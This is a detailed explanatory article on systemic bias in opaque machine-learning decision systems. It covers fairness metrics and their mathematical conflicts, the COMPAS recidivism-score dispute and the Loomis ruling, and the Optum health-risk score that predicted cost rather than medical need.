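# Detecting and correcting systemic bias in opaque machine learning systems

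## How a learned system can be biased without anyone noticing

Machine learning algorithms find the patterns in past cases that best predict their outcomes, so developers do not have to write the rules for a decision themselves. Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use the resulting models to score people. These scores can treat groups unequally, a problem that researchers in computer science, law and philosophy usually call algorithmic bias. The bias is hard to notice partly because a biased model can still perform well on the measure its operators watch.

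Suppose a lender trains a model to predict which applicants will default, then tests it on 1,000 former customers whose repayment records it holds. The model gives each customer a score and flags those who score above a chosen threshold as likely defaulters. The lender plans to refuse any future applicant the model flags. In the test, the model classifies 900 of the 1,000 customers correctly, and a manager who sees that figure will probably approve the model.

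But 900 of those customers belong to one ethnic group and 100 to another. The model is right about 92% of the larger group and 72% of the smaller. Among customers who repaid in full, it would have refused one in twenty in the larger group and one in four in the smaller. Nobody intended this disparity, and it barely affects overall accuracy. If the model had been wrong about every member of the smaller group, it would still have been right about 83% of all customers.

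### A difference and an unfair difference

Systemic bias is a repeated difference in how a system treats groups of people. The difference comes from the system's data, design or target (the quantity developers train it to predict) rather than from chance. The lender's model meets that definition. It wrongly refused 20 of the 80 reliable borrowers in the smaller group. If it had wrongly refused 5% of reliable borrowers in both groups, it would have refused about four of those 80, though chance might have made that one or eight.

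Whether the difference is unfair is a further judgement. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) attribute much of the confusion about bias to writers who switch between descriptive and pejorative uses of the word. They prefer an older, neutral meaning, "deviation from a standard", under which the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the population, but judging whether either deviation is wrong requires more evidence and a moral standard. Developers may even want a statistical bias. Danks and London imagine a model for allocating health care whose developers alter the training data to match a population they consider just, so that the model does not preserve the present one.

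Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out in *Algorithmic bias* that bias also depends on context, since identical code for directing student support could be biased at one university and unbiased at another. Not everyone likes the neutral usage. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes "unjust" and "discriminatory" in the definition, and reports critics' complaint that such an abstract word makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical fault. The complaint has force, but the neutral sense lets people establish that a difference exists before they argue about whether it is wrong, and those two disputes call for different evidence.

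### Measuring the difference

The lender's test results, split by group, look like this.

| | Repaid, model approves | Repaid, model refuses | Defaulted, model refuses | Defaulted, model approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 684 | 36 | 144 | 36 | 900 |
| Smaller group | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 100 |

One customer in five defaulted in each group. That share is the base rate, and because it is equal here, nobody can explain the gap by saying that the smaller group contains worse borrowers. Four further measures come straight from the counts:

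- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, in this case a loan: 720 of 900 (80%) in the larger group and 68 of 100 (68%) in the smaller.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the outcome: 36 of 720 (5%) against 20 of 80 (25%).
- The false negative rate is the share the model misses among people who do have the outcome: 36 of 180 (20%) against 8 of 20 (40%).
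- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 144 of 180 (80%) against 12 of 32 (37.5%).

The denominators are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged. In the smaller group, that would give 20 of 32, or 62.5%, which is the share of flags that are wrong rather than the false positive rate.

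The choice of measure also affects how biased a system appears. Dividing the smaller group's selection rate by the larger group's gives an impact ratio of 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Yet the false positive rates differ by a factor of five. When base rates also differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both its error rates and its predictive value, a conflict made famous by the COMPAS criminal risk score. How much harm an error does depends on what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extra false positives among Black prisoners look unfair if a flag means staying in prison, but much less so if it brings a place on a helpful programme.

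### Why nobody draws up the table

A system is opaque when the people judging it cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises as deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and human reasoning.

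Companies that keep a model secret usually justify it by saying that the model is a trade secret or that people who know how it works will game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that either worry can be genuine, but argue that both also let decision-makers hide error, bias and self-interest, and that regulators should not take them at face value.

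A system can be opaque to most people simply because they cannot read code. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests better education and independent experts who advise those affected. But even an expert who could understand a model in principle may fail to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, such an expert may be unable to explain how the training data produced the model's parameters or why a given input leads to a given output. Developers can choose a simpler model that people can read, though it may be less accurate.

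Yet the lender's table can be built from decisions, outcomes and group membership, without looking inside the model. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations can publish error rates by group without giving away trade secrets or helping anyone to cheat. The pattern is hidden mostly because it exists only in the aggregate, and each person affected sees one decision. A reliable borrower whom the lender refuses may be sure that the refusal was a mistake, but she cannot tell from it that the model makes the same mistake five times as often with people in her group.

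The lender's staff see more decisions but few of the mistakes. Once the model is in use, a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so no record shows that the refusal was wrong. Fazelpour and Danks describe this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The invented lender could count its false positives only because it tested the model on people who already had loans. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), from the US Department of Justice and other federal agencies, warned that opacity makes it harder for developers and businesses, as well as individuals, to know whether a system is fair.

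### How bias gets in

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two colleagues. One builds a smile detector, finds that it misses more smiles in women than in men, and improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other builds a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. It rates few women as suitable, so he also collects more data on women, but the results don't change. Describing both problems as "biased data" doesn't help fix either one, because their causes differ. The smile detector had too few examples to learn from, while the hiring model learned from a faulty measure of suitability, and more ratings of the same kind repeated the fault.

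The smile detector's problem was unrepresentative data. Training typically minimises the average error over all the examples, so a group that supplies few of them has little influence on the result. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a model trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising bridegrooms, among other things, in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Sampling the population accurately does not guarantee a fix, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a perfect sample, which may still be too few examples to learn from. Including equal numbers from each group does not guarantee one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers traced a gap in face analysis to training pictures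 of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, and the model had come to rely on make-up as a sign of being female.

The hiring model was trained on past decisions as if they were correct. Developers do this because every training example needs an answer, and the past decision is often the only one on record. If former employers call a woman unreliable after a few absences and excuse a man with the same record, a model that learns from their references will rank her lower. The same problem occurred before modern machine learning. Between 1982 and 1986, a computer program based on earlier admissions decisions at St George's Hospital Medical School in London kept out as many as 60 women and ethnic minority applicants a year.

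Accurate records can also perpetuate injustice. Black Americans have on average less income and wealth than white Americans, in part because of past discrimination, so a lending model that weighs income correctly will approve them less often. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and better measurement does not remove it. People reasonably disagree about whether the fault lies in the model or in the society around it.

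A poorly chosen prediction target can do harm even when every record is correct. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university that wants to predict "student success" and must choose a numerical measure of it. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades, and an admissions office that relies on it will reject more of them. Models of criminal risk commonly predict arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A well-known American health score predicted spending rather than illness.

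Bias can also come from feedback, in which a system's decisions shape the data used to train its successor. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 new applications like those in its test. It makes 788 loans, of which 68 go to the smaller group, so a group with 10% of the applicants supplies 8.6% of the new repayment records. A model trained on those records learns even less about the group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that in extreme cases a population vanishes from the training data. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender that charges risky-looking customers more interest makes them more likely to default.

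In the standard example of a runaway feedback loop, the police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods because they recorded crime there before, whatever the actual crime rate. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies feedback loops and simulates some of them in a recommender system, found that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

### Deleting the protected attribute

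Fazelpour and Danks write that withholding protected attributes from a model "almost never succeeds" as a remedy for bias. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics forbids basing certain unequal treatment. Withholding them is an obvious remedy to try because a model that never receives anyone's ethnicity seems unable to discriminate by it.

A model can be biased against an ethnic group even if its data doesn't record ethnicity, because other variables act as proxies. Suppose a city has two ethnic groups, and 80 of the 100 people in the smaller group live in the east, compared with 90 of the 900 in the larger group. If loan officers used to mark the smaller group down, a model trained on their decisions will learn that an eastern postcode predicts refusal. If it then refuses everyone in the east, it turns away 80% of the smaller group and 10%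 of the larger. Deleting the postcode may not remove the bias, because a learning algorithm can combine many weak clues, such as schools, first names and employers, into a strong one.

Deleting every proxy would require agreement on what a proxy is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several rival accounts. If any variable that correlates strongly with the protected attribute is a proxy, many useful variables would have to be deleted. If a variable is a proxy only when its predictive power comes entirely from that correlation, postcode can be kept, because it also reflects wealth and income. On a historical account, postcode is a proxy because housing discrimination helped create the correlation.

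Deleting the group column would not address the cause in the lender's original case anyway. If the model does badly with the smaller group because it was trained mostly on data about other people, hiding who belongs to which group does not make up for the missing data. Deletion also removes the column the lender needs to draw up the table.

### The belief that awareness is enough

A common assumption is that people will correct a bias once they know about it. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers some support for this. It credits better awareness over the past few decades with somewhat more equitable decisions in health care, education, hiring and public policy, but does not quantify the effect. For the assumption to hold for any particular system, four premises must all be true.

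1. Someone will see the bias. A person with access to decisions, outcomes and group membership has to carry out an audit, a structured test of the system for bias, and has to choose a measure on which the difference shows.
2. Those who see it will agree that it is a bias. The lender might cite its impact ratio of 0.85 and a refused applicant the fivefold gap in false positives. They have to reach the same verdict on whether the difference is systemic, and on whether it is wrong.
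3. They will be able to repair it. Some correction, whether to the data, the target, the model, the threshold or the way people use the scores, has to act on the actual cause without doing comparable damage elsewhere.
4. They will choose to repair it, and the repair will last. Whoever controls the system has to want the correction enough to pay for it, and the correction has to go on working with new applicants, new training data and later versions of the model.

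## The COMPAS risk score and the choice of fairness measure

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants and offenders by how likely they are to commit another crime. Its maker is the American company Northpointe, which later took the trading name equivant. In 2016, journalists compared the scores with arrest records and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this. Both sides' figures were largely correct, so the dispute is a good test of the assumption that people who see a difference between groups will agree on whether it is a bias.

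A COMPAS assessment draws on the person's criminal file and an interview. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on whether judges may consider the scores at sentencing, describes a report with three bars showing the risk of misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. A separate section covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for substance abuse. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff supervise and treat offenders, but courts also adopted it. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the statewide tool in 2012, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

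Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the scores came from 137 questions and that the company had revealed only the basics of the formula, such as that it includes education and employment. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later objected that most of those questions concern needs and do not enter the risk score. A defendant can check the answers on his own report but not how the program weighs them. In the Wisconsin case, the state and the defence disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. An expert witness told the trial judge that the court did not know whether the program compared the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

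### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica was able to analyse COMPAS without its formula, using only scores, outcomes and race. It chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and it obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 through a records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, which is roughly what the score is meant to predict, according to Northpointe's own guide. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag.

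These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
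| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as a risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, the gap in false positives widened, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

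Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong test. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the company argued for predictive parity, which requires flagged people to reoffend at the same rate in every group. The bottom row of the table comes close to that. The small difference is in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica alleged, since flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely than flagged white defendants to be arrested again. Another group of critics tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed. They compared reoffending rates between groups at every score, rather than on either side of a threshold.

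Some of the criticism concerned ProPublica's data and statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had left too many reoffenders in the two-year sample. This inflates the base rates and predictive values, but false positive rates count only people who did not reoffend, so the racial gap in those rates remains. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, is less certain. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to reconstruct parts of the formula. The reconstruction suggests that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than Northpointe had stated and that, once analysts allow for this, it need not depend on race. The researchers also think that COMPAS scores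 may often be miscomputed. Northpointe could settle how the score depends on age and race by publishing the formula.

Hamilton (2019) studied how the two sides argued and lists the choice of which error to count and the choice of accuracy measure among their strategies. The dispute was about more than presentation, because even a better score could not have satisfied everyone, although many people at the time hoped it would.

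### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the two sides' figures. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN will reoffend and (1 − p)N will not. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The score flags every reoffender except those it misses, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct flags.
2. Among all flags, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one.
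3. The number of wrong flags is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, meaning that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Suppose it also misses 35% of reoffenders in both groups. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the score correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. With two wrong flags for every three correct ones, it also flags about 217 of the 500 other people, a false positive rate of 43.3%. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and 130 of the 700 other people, a false positive rate of 18.6%. The gap in false positive rates is due entirely to the difference in base rates.

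Closing that gap in false positive rates requires a tradeoff. Lowering the higher rate to 18.6% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 72% of the reoffenders in that group instead of 35%. Alternatively, both groups could have a false positive rate of 43.3% and a false negative rate of 35%, but a flag would then be correct 60% of the time in one group and 39% in the other.

In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with similar predictive value for both races had to have some unequal error rates. Chouldechova found a large imbalance even when only scores above 7 were flagged, the threshold some critics thought ProPublica should have used instead of 4. Another commercial score also had an imbalance. In a 2006 study cited by ProPublica, covering 532 residents of a work-release programme, it wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans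 and 27.7% of white people as high risk. However, the equation does not require the gap to be as large as the one ProPublica found, or require Black defendants to have the higher false positive rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability, with no threshold. They set three conditions:

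- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration requires the average score in a group to equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

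Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies whether a human judge or a program assigns the probabilities. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate but not both.

When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, if only by giving everyone the same score, but a given model may still fail to. The invented lender's two groups defaulted equally often, yet its model wrongly refused one group five times as often as the other, and a company in that position cannot cite the theorem to explain the difference.

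### Which measure should count

The case for predictive value is that a judge sees a defendant's score but does not know what the defendant will do. If a 7 meant a higher risk for white defendants than for Black ones, she would have a reason to interpret the score differently by race, which she should not have if the score is fair.

Defenders of this view also argue that error rates mislead when base rates differ. Suppose every defendant has either a 70% or a 30% chance of reoffending, and an ideal score flags only those with a 70% chance. In one group half the people are at the higher risk, and in the other a quarter are. The base rates are then 50% and 40%, close to Broward County's, and 70% of those flagged in each group reoffend. But the false positive rates are 30% and 12.5%, and the false negative rates are 30% and 56%. The score applies one standard to everybody, yet it produces much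 the same pattern that ProPublica found. To equalize the error rates, a court would have to detain lower-risk people in one group or release higher-risk people in the other. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward data to estimate how much such constraints would reduce public safety, and concluded that the reduction can be large.

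The argument for comparing error rates focuses on defendants who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra penalty for such defendants in one group compared with another is that amount multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a flag that adds twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not, even if differences in base rates explain the gap in false positive rates.

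ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests and assumed that they were a fair measure of crime. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups commit a crime, and that police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group but 70% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36% and 28%, and a score that predicts arrest accurately will rate the first group as more dangerous even though both groups offend at the same rate. Neither predictive values nor error rates will reveal the problem, because analysts calculate both from the same arrests. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, note that prior convictions, an input to risk scores, may similarly reflect racial disparities in policing and prosecution as much as actual crime. The Broward records cannot show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from unequal chances of arrest. This seems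 the most serious objection to Northpointe's defence, since equal predictive value is reassuring only if the score predicts what courts care about.

A high score also had lower predictive value for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. In the Wisconsin case, the defendant objected to any use of gender, and the court replied that a tool that ignored it would misclassify both sexes. Meeting Northpointe's preferred standard for both sexes therefore requires using gender, a protected attribute that many people would expect a fair system to leave out.

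### The warning to Wisconsin's judges

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned this when he refused probation and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the formula was secret.

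The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica had published its findings, which the opinion cites. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required every report that contains a COMPAS score to carry a written advisement with five cautions:

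- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores class a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
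- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections to use in treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

By then the state had been using COMPAS for four years. The court's remedy was to tell judges about the problem. It did not order Northpointe to disclose the formula or change the score.

The caution about minority offenders gives neither the size of the disparity nor the measure on which it appears, so it is unclear how a judge should use it. A judge worried about false positives might discount high scores for Black defendants, while one who looked at predictive value might not, because flagged Black defendants in Broward County were arrested again slightly more often than flagged white ones. The limits on using the score are also hard to apply. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, praised the opinion's sophistication but told ProPublica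 that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, and that judges might struggle to follow the instructions. Loomis's judge had said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, although he had cited the score among his reasons at sentencing.

No study appears to have measured whether the advisement changed sentences in Wisconsin. The closest evidence comes from *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021), in which 878 lay Americans with jury experience received the court's warnings. The warnings changed their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions about bail. Judges have training and experience that these participants lacked, so the result cannot establish what happened in Wisconsin's courts, but it gives little reason to expect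 that the advisement changed sentences.

### What judges do with risk scores

It is also unclear how many courts still use COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica described Northpointe's software as among the most widely used in the country. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon, in an *Online Appendix*, but the list covers tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how widely COMPAS is used. The best field evidence on judges' use of risk scores comes from studies of other tools.

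The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) urged judges and policymakers to take great care with risk assessment tools, because their effects depend on how judges use them. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky changed the recommendations that judges received in bail cases while the underlying predictions stayed the same, which made it possible to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions. The recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. A warning about a score's accuracy may therefore not cover all of the score's influence if it comes with a recommendation.

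In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the score and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, with cash bail required of more people who would not have committed a crime if released.

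Virginia's courts began to use risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical except that only one group received a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration. The offenders with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score did influence judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

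Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing changes over time among offenders it covered with changes among those it did not. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less as the years passed.

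Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they receive high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the scores, the probability of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Overriding a score can be a considered moral choice, but it is counted as a mistake when accuracy is measured.

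The same discretion had a different effect on racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had widened racial disparities in sentencing statewide, though their estimates did not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities did grow, however, in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. No adjustment to the formula would correct this difference in leniency.

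## The American health-risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for people with complex illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better coordination of treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores patients to identify those likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

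In October 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that one of the largest of these tools underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers did not name the tool, but journalists and New York officials soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute had to accept arrests as a measure of crime, but the health researchers had medical records as well as bills, so they could check whether cost was a good measure of need.

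### Sicker patients with the same scores

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that the team found the bias by accident. They were studying the effects of care management programmes when routine statistical checks showed Black patients getting lower scores than equally sick white patients. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

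At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Going by earlier studies, the gap in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

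To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would not necessarily reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the model was meant to predict.

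### How an accurate model under-serves a group

Optum's model used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input. Suppose it scores two patients, Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black.

1. Carol has three chronic conditions. She sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $6,000 a year.
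2. Denise has five chronic conditions. She lives far from a clinic and cannot easily take time off work, so she misses appointments. Her care costs $1,200 per condition, which also comes to $6,000.
3. The model predicts $6,000 for each woman. The next year each costs exactly $6,000, so the model has made no error about either of them.
4. The programme takes patients with predicted costs above $7,000. Carol would qualify with a fourth condition, which would bring her costs to $8,000. Denise would not qualify until she had a sixth, at $7,200.

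If Carol and Denise are typical of their groups, the programme admits white patients with four conditions and turns away Black patients with five. More data would not help, because a model that gave Denise a higher score would overestimate her costs.

In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why. They point to poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and to discrimination and distrust. They also cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Whatever the causes, they conclude, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

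### Why accuracy checks missed it

Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore calibrated by race, much as COMPAS was, but for spending. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, and also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Such a test cannot show that cost is the wrong target, because it uses the same target as the model.

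In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026), Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They propose that auditors of any AI system ask who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why the target represents the underlying goal.

The researchers could ask that question because Obermeyer's employer gave him access to the data. The health system he worked for had bought Optum's software and let him use the scores and patient data for research at no charge, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*. With scores and bills alone, the team would have concluded that the model was fair. The medical records revealed the gap in illness, and the team could explain it because they knew what the model was trained to predict.

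As with COMPAS, the researchers did not need to follow the model's calculations. In his US Senate testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that regulators and buyers should test such models on independent data, and that a developer whose model predicts costs should not be allowed to say it predicts "health needs".

### Choosing another target

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

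| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. But the new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a new target can do than the 46.5% from the simulated swaps, although Ragnedda and Ruiu, among others, present the larger figure as the result of replacing cost with a better measure of need.

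After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in this national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and Optum then tried a correction together, keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

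That is a large improvement from one change, but it calls for some caution. The new target included health, so a gap measured in illnesses could be expected to shrink. The experiment also used stored records, so it could not show whether more Black patients would get places in the program or become healthier.

### After the study

Optum thanked the researchers but told Nature that their conclusion was "misleading", because the cost model was only one of many elements meant to guide the selection of patients. It said the most important was the doctor's expertise. But the hospital's doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

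During the pandemic, Optum criticized the study more strongly. A spokesman said that it had "grossly mischaracterized" a tool for predicting costs, based on one health system's incorrect use of it. Obermeyer agreed that the tool predicted costs equally well for both races, but replied that everyone was "very obviously using it to predict risk", as Massive Science reports. An undated Optum product page supports his point, since it recommends Impact Pro for working out which people need "specialized intervention programs".

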